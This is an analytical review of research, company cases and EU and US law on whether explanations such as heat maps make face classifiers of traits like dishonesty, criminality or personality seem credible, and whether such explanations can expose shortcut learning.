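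Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty explanations increase trust in a meal-planning app. Thirty people with a background in computing chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw placebic, or empty, ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two people who saw no explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who saw real explanations and nine of the ten who saw placebic ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

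The questionnaire measured trust in a system, while the salad choice measured whether people accepted one recommendation. Groups of ten are too small to settle much. If the explanations had no effect on what people chose, a split as uneven as zero and four would occur about 9% of the time. One of the empty explanations also gave users a weak reason to eat the salad. It told them that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. Eiband and colleagues present their result as grounds for a larger study, and sensibly suggest that experiments compare real explanations with both empty ones and none.

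A plausible explanation can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, gives stronger evidence about belief in single predictions. Most earlier experiments had used software that was much more accurate than people. In one on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help from software that scored 87%. Almost anything that makes people agree with such software will seem to improve their judgment, so Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as its users. Roughly 100 online workers in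 each condition judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of them, and people working alone were right on about 86%. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words, which in some conditions were selected by LIME. Another task used 20 questions from a law school admission test, with written arguments for the AI's answer.

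Workers were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the confidence figure, but explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In a pilot with 50 workers per condition, highlighting words for both possible answers reduced this effect, presumably because people considered the alternative. A heat map that shows only why a face counts as dishonest does not help people do that.

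*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on software that identified birds and everyday objects in pictures. (These researchers are not the ones who developed TCAV.) Nearly 1,000 people took part in the experiments. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

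Both tasks concern belief in single predictions. The 60% figure shows how easily people accept visual explanations of mistakes, but not how many would have believed the predictions without explanations, because everyone in that task saw one. *HIVE* also includes a measure closer to trust in a system. Participants preferred a model with explanations and would switch to one without them only if its accuracy was 6.2% to 10.9% higher. A vendor could take that as a reason to add heat maps to any product, regardless of what the maps show.

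In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants who used an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A face classifier would therefore probably lose credibility if its explanation highlighted a patch of wall, but not if it highlighted the mouth. This doesn't prove that highlighting the mouth would raise anyone's opinion of the classifier.

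### When explanations make people more careful

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make its answers easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In a maze, for example, a line showing the proposed route would let someone see at a glance whether it runs through a wall.

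A face classifier offers nothing comparable. With the dishonesty map, the recruiter can easily check that the applicant's lips are pressed together. That confirms only the description of the photograph, but she may think she has confirmed that the applicant lies. An explanation that is easy to check could therefore make her more confident for the wrong reason. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it by asking people what they had checked.

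### How much carries over to faces

The direct test would show people a classifier of a contested trait, with and without an explanation, and measure all three beliefs. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Bowyer and colleagues warn that belief in software that detects criminality could do great harm to society, but they examined the software rather than its audience. ChaLearn asked its contest jury whether explanations of personality judgements seemed scientific, but had no comparison group without explanations. The claim that explanations lend credibility to face reading therefore rests on inference from related tasks.

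Experiments provide fairly good evidence that explanations make people more likely to believe individual predictions by an AI. In Bansal's review experiment, people accepted more of the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, and *HIVE* found that many people are convinced by explanations of wrong answers even when the explanations are pictures. But neither experiment involved judging anything like character. People can tell what a review means by reading it, and Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A recruiter who rejects an applicant as dishonest will probably never find out whether she was right, so she has less chance to correct a mistaken belief.

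To keep participants' prior knowledge from affecting the results, Kim, Meister and colleagues also used birds that few people can identify and hid the names of the categories. With faces, prior beliefs would be a large part of the effect. People already agree about which faces look trustworthy, so a map that matched their impression could seem to confirm it. A map that contradicted it might fail to persuade them, as the bogus explanations did with people who had their own opinions about songs.

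Explanations have a weak average effect on trust in a system, and individual results vary widely. Adding a heat map may not make buyers trust a face classifier, although *HIVE* suggests that they might prefer one that has it.

The third belief has the least evidence, yet the charge that explanations legitimize face reading depends mainly on it. The AI experiments did not test it, because participants had no reason to doubt that birds belong to species or that reviews can be positive. Only the lie-detector question was about whether a technology could do what its promoters said, and adding a picture barely changed the answers. Written neuroscience had a more reliable effect, but on how satisfying people found an explanation. The claim that heat maps make people believe in face reading is therefore unproven, and the brain-image studies suggest that any effect would be small. The evidence that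 written reasons strengthen this belief is somewhat better.

Averages from students and online workers may also be a poor guide to how the editors, doctors and managers who decide whether to accept these systems would respond. The neuroscientists in Weisberg's experiment were harder to impress than the novices, but they were experts in the material she had added. A pediatrician who knows a great deal about autism may know nothing about Grad-CAM, and would then read a heat map of a child's face more like a novice.

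A proper experiment would need at least three groups. One would see only the classifier's score and accuracy figure, another would also see a faithful heat map, and the third would instead see a placebo map with the score and accuracy figure, perhaps an outline of the eyes and lips. Everyone would say whether they believed the score, whether they would use the product and whether such software could work at all. The brain image's effect was about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with a typical spread of 0.6. If the map's effect on the last question were that small, the researchers would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

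## Whether explanations can expose a bad classifier

A heat map can also make people trust a face classifier less. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained networks to classify about 3,300 Danish election candidates as left-wing or right-wing. They had cropped each photograph to a small square around the face and removed the color, since Danish parties use red and blue. But the average Grad-CAM map for the men showed that the network was relying on shirt collars. When they cropped the men's pictures again to leave only the face, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. Guessing would give 50%, so more than a quarter of the network's advantage had come from outside the face. Without the map, they would probably have attributed all of that advantage to men's faces.

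### Horses and chest X-rays

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two programs that both recognized horses well in a standard research collection of 9,963 pictures. Heat maps for one program, a deep neural network, marked the horse and rider. Maps for the other, an older type of classifier, mostly marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source that nobody had noticed before.

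The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures to check what the maps suggested. The older program's horse score dropped sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older program classified the car as a horse.

A study of chest X-rays is closer to face reading. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in the same way as several published systems. The X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and those of other patients from a single American hospital. Each label therefore had its own source, a flaw shared by Hashemi and Hall's criminality study. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

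The drop showed that something was wrong, and heat maps helped to identify the problem. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the picture, arrows drawn on it, or the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease, and that hospitals should not use such systems until somebody has examined them with explanation methods.

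Accuracy figures would not have revealed the tags, the markers or the collars. The maps did, but under favorable conditions. The marks were visible and lay away from what the classifier was supposed to examine, and the people reading the maps were experts. Some of them already had doubts; DeGrave's team suspected a shortcut from the start, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

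### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who have no such suspicion. The researchers trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or recognize dog breeds. In the training pictures for a single category, they planted one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to pictures from other categories. They counted the classifier as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of those pictures to the category linked to the signal, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

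When the picture contained the tag, heat maps of the faulty classifiers marked it fairly well, but they were much worse at revealing the blur. Heat maps of normal classifiers also marked the tag, even though those classifiers did not rely on it, so a user could easily raise a false alarm. TCAV, the concept method, gave fewer false alarms and could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them.

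The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
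| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifier, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. That is right if the aim is rejection, but heat maps did have some effect on unwarned participants. They lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal one's at 4. A rating of 3 might make a buyer ask another question, though it might not stop the purchase. The medians are also rough, since warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the normal one.

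Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain evidence of a shortcut, even when people can't see that evidence. For each kind of planted mark, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. They trained another program to tell from a heat map which kind of classifier had produced it. On classifiers it had not seen, this program was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on pictures without the mark. However, it had learned from dozens of classifiers with the fault it was looking for, which somebody auditing a face-reading product wouldn't have.

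Later results depend a good deal on the setup. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in the training pictures of a sheep classifier. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a test picture but didn't reveal the patch, because the test picture didn't contain one. But *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that had learned to associate a white square in one corner with cars. On pictures without the square, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. A user who repeatedly saw an empty corner highlighted would probably get suspicious.

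Software can also search many explanations for patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heat maps by similarity and found that their neural network recognized some airplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture, which they had missed when inspecting the maps by eye. An automated search described in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that sound classifiers had learned, and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

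### Confounds on the face

Bad classifiers are harder to expose when they judge faces, because many confounds are part of the face in the photograph. If a map of the regions a classifier relies on highlights a collar, the problem is obvious. But a classifier that relies on a smile can produce the same map as one that relies on the shape of the lips, since both highlight the mouth. A classifier that relies on head angle could likewise produce a map that seems to show bone structure.

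Rasmussen and colleagues, for example, wrote that the women's heat maps "gave no cause for concern" because the network relied overwhelmingly on facial features, especially the eyes and mouth. Yet the network's right-wing scores correlated with how happy the women looked (0.15, compared with 0.17 for men). The correlation is small and doesn't prove that the network used smiles, but the heat maps could not have ruled that out. The researchers found the correlation only because they measured expressions separately.

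Cues other than facial anatomy can be informative by themselves. In the Facebook sample of Kosinski's *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, head angle alone predicted political orientation 58% of the time and expression alone 57%. Adding glasses and facial hair brought the total to 59%, compared with 73% for the full algorithm. These cues, at least as Kosinski measured them, therefore explain only part of the algorithm's accuracy. A heatmap that highlights the chin could not show whether the rest came from anatomy.

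Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tried both kinds of confound on photographs of celebrities. They trained one network to recognize smiles in photographs with a corner watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. It scored 94% on pictures with the same pattern and 51% on a balanced set, and its heat maps clearly showed the watermark. They trained another to recognize blond hair in a collection where hair color almost always matched the person's sex. When they grouped this network's maps by similarity, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, they could not reliably separate the men from the women. The groups often reflected background color instead.

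Delzer and Bender attribute this partly to the many features that indicate sex, such as eyebrows, make-up and the shape of the chin. The comparison is imperfect because the second network also depended less on its confound and only a few photographs broke the pattern. Still, the method had trouble with the kind of confound that face classifiers are likely to pick up.

### Four tests for a face classifier

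A tester can learn more by changing the pictures or the training data than by looking at a map. The invented dishonesty classifier relies only on smiles and is right 90% of the time. Suppose a rival company uses the same booking photographs and staff portraits to train a classifier that relies only on the width of the jaw. It flags 70% of the booking photographs and 30% of the staff portraits, so it is right 70% of the time. If a sound classifier is defined, for now, as one that predicts its label from a lasting feature of the face, the jaw classifier is sound and the smile classifier is not.

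| Test | Smile classifier | Jaw classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the same two sources | 90% correct | 70% correct |
| Faces hidden, backgrounds kept | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| Smiles removed from 100 staff portraits | Flags rise from 10 to 100 | Flags stay at 30 |
| New pictures by one photographer, nobody smiling | 50% correct | 70% correct |
| Map compared with that of a classifier for smiles | Both mark the mouth | One marks the jaw, the other the mouth |

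Hiding the face resembles the test that exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans responded to faint expressions on his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. A sound face classifier should do no better than chance once the face is covered, while one that relies on a wall or a collar will stay accurate. Both invented classifiers fall to 50% accuracy, so the smile classifier passes this test despite being flawed.

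The tester should also train a new classifier on the backgrounds alone. It would probably do very well on the company's collection, because every booking photograph was taken in a police station. That would show that the collection offers a shortcut, though it wouldn't prove that either product uses it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a similar check on chest X-rays, with detectors that each respond to one photographic difference. If a detector's AUC is clearly different from 0.5, a classifier could use that photographic difference to predict the label. One public collection failed the check for sharpness and contrast, while three that medical professionals had curated passed.

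In the editing test, the tester changes one feature, such as glasses or expression, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A sound classifier's score should barely change. The tester also needs a control edit of similar size, like DeGrave's random patches, because a network may react to traces of the editing. Photographing the same people with and without a smile avoids those traces. Leuner's test on six restyled portraits was a small version of this.

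Testers can edit only the features they think of, but software can help them find others. Delzer and Bender used a program that looks for a small, realistic change to an image that reverses a classifier's answer. The program added a smile to one face that the network had classified as not smiling. In another such image, it left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder.

Photographs from a new source help only if they don't have the same confound. The smile classifier would score about 90% again on another police force's booking photographs and another company's staff portraits. DeGrave and colleagues warn about this problem because their networks could also detect a patient's sex and position at new hospitals, and either could serve as a shortcut there. A safer test is to have one photographer take everybody's picture under the same conditions. The smile classifier then flags everyone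 and is right about half of them, while the jaw classifier still scores 70%. Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than a confound, such as a label that means something different at the new source, so the tester should check for those.

The last test trains a classifier on an arbitrary grouping with the same photographic difference. The company has 5,000 staff portraits, of which 4,500 show a smile. The tester puts 450 smiling and 50 unsmiling people in one group, and 50 smiling and 450 unsmiling people in another. All of them are labelled "honest". A classifier trained to separate the groups can reach 90% accuracy, and its map can show a red patch over the mouth, just like the original product's. So neither the accuracy nor the map is evidence that the product detects dishonesty. A sound classifier's map should look different, as the jaw classifier's does.

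Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a way to measure such resemblance. They divide the pictures into regions and rank the regions by average heat. They then compare the suspect classifier's rankings with those of a classifier trained to recognize the confound, after allowing for what both share with a classifier trained on balanced data. They tried this on celebrity photographs, with hair color as the label and sex as the confound. When only 50 of 10,000 training pictures broke the link between hair color and sex, the correlation between the rankings was between 0.85 and 0.97. It fell as they added more exceptions, and eventually turned negative.

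This is encouraging because the method detected the confound even though it was on the face. But the tester has to name the confound and know which pictures have it. A classifier that relied on lip shape could also match the smile classifier's map without using smiles, so a match is a reason to run the editing test but not enough to condemn a product.

### A classifier that passes every test

The jaw classifier passes all four tests, but its results may still be no evidence about whether someone is honest. Suppose the police stop wide-jawed people more often because they look threatening. Jaw width would then predict who gets arrested, whoever takes the photographs, and a heat map that marked the jaw would faithfully show what the classifier relies on.

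Suppose researchers then check the label by leaving money where 100 flagged and 100 unflagged people will find it, and 30 in each group keep it. This evidence suggests that the classifier cannot predict who will keep money they find, though it is still right about arrests 70% of the time. The four tests could not have revealed this because none of them checks the label "dishonest" against anything people do, and the rival company could truthfully advertise that its product had passed them all.

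## How journals, companies and laws have treated explained face classifiers

Whether such an advertisement helps the company depends on what publishers, buyers and lawmakers ask. In the best-documented cases, they have mostly asked about accuracy, fairness or how the software works, and seldom about whether the label measures the trait it names.

### The Harrisburg announcement

In May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, announced software that could supposedly tell from a picture of a face whether someone was a criminal, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". According to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*, the university took the press release down after harsh criticism, then reissued it unchanged. The paper on the software was supposed to appear in a Springer book series.

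Outsiders could not check the claim because the university and a co-author refused to provide a copy of the paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020). The public got no explanation, only a remark by one of the researchers, Roozbeh Sadeghian, that such tools can "extract minute features in an image that are highly predictive of criminality", which appears in Input's *Researchers still foolishly think AI can predict criminality by looking at photos*. The only public evidence for this apparent discovery about faces was the accuracy figure. Bowyer and colleagues had reached a much higher figure with a program that only told two collections of photographs apart.

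In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter. Vice's *Over 1,000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* reported that the letter demanded that Springer withdraw the paper, condemn such methods and promise not to publish similar studies. The BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* reported 1,700 signatories.

The letter mainly argued that software trained on arrest and court records will repeat the choices of police and judges. This also undermines the promise of "no racial bias". Suppose 100 people in each of two ethnic groups have committed the same crime, and the police arrest 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. Software that reproduced the arrest records perfectly would flag twice as many people in the first group for the same crime. Its developer could still call it unbiased, because it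 would show no errors for either group when checked against those records.

Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. It said the series editor had decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject the paper and had told the researchers on 22 June. If those dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, although the criticism in May may have influenced it. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so we don't know whether the reviewers objected to the labels, the photographs or something else. The signatories told MIT Technology Review that they would keep pressing their other two demands.

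Chelsea Barabas, one of the letter's authors, said that race science keeps emerging "because publishers publish it". She had a point. Earlier that year a Springer Nature journal had published Hashemi and Hall's criminality study, which they then withdrew over missing ethics approval. (The publisher's later retractions of autism papers did at least cite unreliable data as well as missing consent.)

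But a ban on all similar studies, read literally, could keep out useful work, such as Leuner's replication, which weakened the case for prenatal hormones as an explanation, and the deliberately flawed classifier that Bowyer and colleagues built as a warning. Editors could stop many of the bad papers just by asking who assigned the labels and adopting Bowyer's rule against taking each group's photographs from a different source.

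### Faception's argument from DNA

Faception, an Israeli start-up, marketed its technology directly to buyers. According to The Washington Post's *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016), the company claimed that the technology could identify terrorists, pedophiles, white-collar criminals, geniuses and great poker players by their faces. ABA Journal's *Company claims its technology can pick out criminals by facial analysis* quotes the causal explanation given by its chief executive, Shai Gilboa: "Our personality is determined by our DNA and reflected in our face."

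Genes could influence both the face and the personality without one revealing the other. Genes also determine eye color and blood group, but nobody can tell a person's blood group from their eye color. Popular Science's *Start-up is selling AI that claims to identify terrorists* similarly objects that we don't know whether the genes that control appearance have anything to do with those that influence behavior.

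Faception also claimed 80% accuracy and a $750,000 contract with "a homeland security agency". Popular Science took the accuracy figure to mean that one in five people classified as terrorists would be innocent. The share would be far higher, because terrorists are so rare. If 100 of a million travelers were terrorists, and the software classified 80% of them and 80% of everyone else correctly, more than 99.9% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

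### HireVue stops scoring faces

HireVue, a company in Utah, has published far more about its product. Employers use it to record job applicants answering set questions, and software scores the answers. Some of its models used to factor in applicants' facial movements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. EPIC (2021) says that HireVue claimed to measure applicants' "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", and that the complaint called its tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that AI researchers had called the company's methods "digital snake oil".

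HireVue discontinued facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. It removed the feature from older models as each came up for its annual review.

In a blog post, *Industry leadership*, the company's chief data scientist explained why it had dropped facial analysis (Zuloaga, 2021). Zuloaga wrote that for most jobs visual analysis had "far less correlation to job performance" than other parts of the assessment, and that it added little once the software had analyzed an applicant's words. Comparing scores with job performance is the right kind of test, but Zuloaga presented facial analysis as redundant and did not concede that it had been invalid. Another vendor could conclude from the post that faces do reveal something about competence, only less than words do.

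### What the auditors checked

The same post publicized an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) and quoted its finding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". That finding is limited to fairness and bias. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that the auditors considered a single use of one type of product, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software ranked the applicants. Those at the top went on to an interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

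HireVue's main measure of fairness was the adverse impact ratio:

ratio = pass rate of the lowest-scoring group / pass rate of the highest-scoring group

If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8 in US hiring guidelines. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the right people pass. A lottery would score about 1, and so would the invented dishonesty classifier if men and women smiled equally often.

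ORCAA considered validity only where it was relevant to fairness. It asked whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers would have given applicants, or that applicants would have achieved in psychometric tests, and found that it did. If the reviewers mistook a confident manner for competence, software that accurately predicted their scores would reproduce that error.

The auditors wrote that their audit was not comprehensive and that the use they had examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. Zuloaga nevertheless called that use "a representative pre-built assessment". Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA worked from HireVue's documents, without analyzing its data or testing its models, and accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit in a press release. It compares the audit unfavorably with one of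 a competitor, Pymetrics, for which researchers at Northeastern University examined seven models along with data and source code. The Pymetrics audit was more thorough, but its main result was again that the company met a legal standard for non-discrimination.

A second audit of HireVue did cover validity. Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist, spent 18 hours in meetings and reading documents, and HireVue (2020) released a summary of his findings. The company had told him that its scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and staff turnover, based on 20 studies with 83,569 people. A correlation that high would be impressive, since the scores would account for about 22% of the variation in outcomes. But HireVue had described the outcomes too briefly for Landers to judge what the correlation was based on.

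HireVue also told Landers that average sales had risen after a cosmetics retailer adopted its product, but he noted that the economy had been growing stronger over the same period. He found that the "emotional stability" score in a personality game HireVue sold was more closely related to an established measure of extraversion than to one of emotional stability, which is the kind of failure Coston's test is meant to catch.

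Landers approved of the video interviews on the whole and called them scientifically well reasoned. He did not report separately on facial features, so his figures can't show whether scoring faces had ever helped.

### An explanation of the scores

In March 2022 HireVue announced an "AI Explainability Statement", which it described as the first in its industry (HireVue, 2022). Lawyers had helped with it, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had reviewed it.

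A later edition, HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement*, describes the system clearly. Software transcribes what the applicant says, a language model turns the transcript into 768 numbers, and a statistical formula converts those numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability. The system does not use facial expressions, body language, surroundings or tone of voice. HireVue reports more than 1,100 customers and over 40 million video interviews.

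HireVue explains the scores by removing phrases and sentences from the answers and recording how the scores change, much as researchers cover parts of a photograph. For adaptability, "handle change very easily" was an important phrase. This may well be a faithful account of the model, but people who say they handle change easily don't necessarily do so at work. The accuracy figure in the same document is an average correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of trained humans, not with job performance.

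HireVue also writes that explaining a candidate's score is "essentially a task of describing the Competency being measured" and the level the candidate reached. An applicant who doubts that the software measures adaptability would learn nothing from this, because the explanation assumes that it does.

Judging how people communicate from their words is far more sensible than judging it from their faces, and applicants benefit from knowing which the software uses. Still, a buyer could easily take a document with a regulator's review and lawyers' names behind it as proof that the scores are sound. The 2025 edition also quotes ORCAA's conclusion from 2020, although the company updates its models about once a year. A shorter edition, HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026), again covers when, how and why the company uses the technology.

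### Retorio's bookshelf and Microsoft's withdrawal

In 2021, reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested commercial software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that scored applicants' personalities from short videos. They found that putting on glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf changed the scores. The reporters could run this editing test without access to the model.

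The result counts against the product's validity, since putting on glasses doesn't change how conscientious someone is. Human interviewers probably notice glasses and bookshelves too, as a vendor could point out, but a score based on them would measure the impression an applicant makes rather than the personality the employer paid to have assessed.

In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew software that inferred emotions from faces, along with attributes such as gender, age, hair and make-up. New customers lost access first, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. The company cited privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, and doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and groups of people. The last two are objections to the validity of the inferences, and a better heat map could not have answered them. Microsoft's software did not score personality,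 but these objections apply at least as strongly to personality scores.

Lehr and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots will judge character from faces, so an employer who wants this done no longer needs a specialist vendor.

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some kinds of face reading outright, however well the vendor can explain them.

| Use of the software | Position under the AI Act |
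|---|---|
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Inferring a person's sexual orientation or political opinions from their face | Banned |
| Inferring emotions from faces or voices at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Scoring job applicants' personalities from video | Generally allowed, as a high-risk system |
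| Scoring transcripts of job interviews | Allowed, as a high-risk system |

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on them two days later. Because of the word "solely", the first ban still allows software that helps police assess a suspect if they already have objective facts linking that person to a crime. A program that scored strangers' photographs for criminality wouldn't qualify, because there would be no such facts. Adding each person's address or type of car wouldn't change this, because that is still profiling.

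The ban on inferring sexual orientation and political views applies whether or not the software works, so a regulator can act against a product like Wang and Kosinski's classifier without first settling the argument over that classifier. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the law leaves decisions about publication largely to journals.

Doubts about validity played a bigger part in the ban on emotion recognition. In the Act's preamble, the legislators express serious concern about the scientific basis of such systems, citing their limited reliability and cultural differences in how people express emotion. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment but exclude from it software that infers emotions from written text, because such text is not biometric data.

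These bans mostly don't cover personality scoring. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and conscientiousness is neither. Detecting a smile doesn't count either, unless the software uses the smile to infer an emotion. An employer therefore may not use software that infers happiness from an applicant's smile, but it can apparently use software that infers agreeableness from the same smile, even though the scientific case for that inference is no better. A court might close this gap, for example by finding that a particular product infers emotions when calculating its personality score.

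### Explanations for the systems it allows

Hiring software counts as high-risk, so it is allowed but its providers have legal duties. They must give employers enough information to interpret the scores and use them appropriately, and they must examine their assumptions about what their data are "supposed to measure and represent". The second duty comes close to requiring a check of construct validity, and the dishonesty classifier would do poorly on an honest check.

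Providers of hiring software generally check their own compliance and then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe. A company could declare that its booking photographs represent dishonest people, and no outside body would have to agree before the product went on sale, though authorities can investigate afterwards.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The employer must explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant the dishonesty classifier marked down might learn that the score counted heavily and that the software had responded to "tight lips". This explanation could satisfy the duty without any evidence that tight lips indicate dishonesty. It would also tell the applicant that the employer had judged their face, which they would need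 to know to complain.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the date in force depends on whether that proposal was adopted. The proposal did not postpone the existing bans on face reading. Vendors have been preparing for the duties anyway, and HireVue writes that its explainability statement is partly meant to meet its obligations as a "provider" under the Act.

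American rules on hiring software also deal mainly with procedure. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who analyze video interviews with AI to tell applicants in advance, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. HireVue supported that law. New York City requires a yearly bias audit based on ratios like the one ORCAA described. An employer can comply with both rules without showing that the scores predict job performance.

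The federal hiring guidelines of 1978, which both of HireVue's auditors used as a standard, call for evidence of validity mainly when a test has an adverse impact on a protected group. A vendor that evens out pass rates across groups therefore removes the main legal reason to demand proof that its test works. Landers remarked on HireVue's "quite literal removal of adverse impact" and was not surprised that the scores then showed little of it.

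## What those who supply explanations owe

An explanation provider is anyone who supplies explanations of a model. Where the law doesn't require evidence that a label measures the trait it names, providers could ask for that evidence themselves, though they differ a good deal in what they know and control.

Those who supply explanations differ in what they know and what they control. The developer of an open toolkit such as LIME publishes code that anyone can download, and rarely learns what people explain with it. A vendor that explains its own product knows where the labels came from and can stop selling the product. A paid auditor sees only what the client shows, but decides what the audit report says. A researcher who adds a heat map to a paper chooses the caption, but may know the photographs only from a download page, as many users of the autism dataset did. A company whose chatbot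 gives reasons doesn't choose the faces that people upload, but it trains the model, sets the terms of use and can close accounts.

### The argument for a duty

The case for holding providers responsible runs as follows:

1. An explanation can make people more likely to believe a score without making the score more valid.
2. Providers can foresee this.
3. If the score is wrong, the person it describes bears most of the harm, usually without having chosen the system.
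4. A basic check of the label costs little compared with that harm.
5. People who can cheaply avoid contributing to serious harm to others ought to do so.
6. So providers ought to check the label, or get somebody else to check it, before they supply an explanation.

Experiments support the first premise, that explanations affect belief, fairly well for single predictions but only weakly for the belief that software can read character at all. If the premise turned out to be false, providers would still owe people honesty, but this argument that they owe more would fail.

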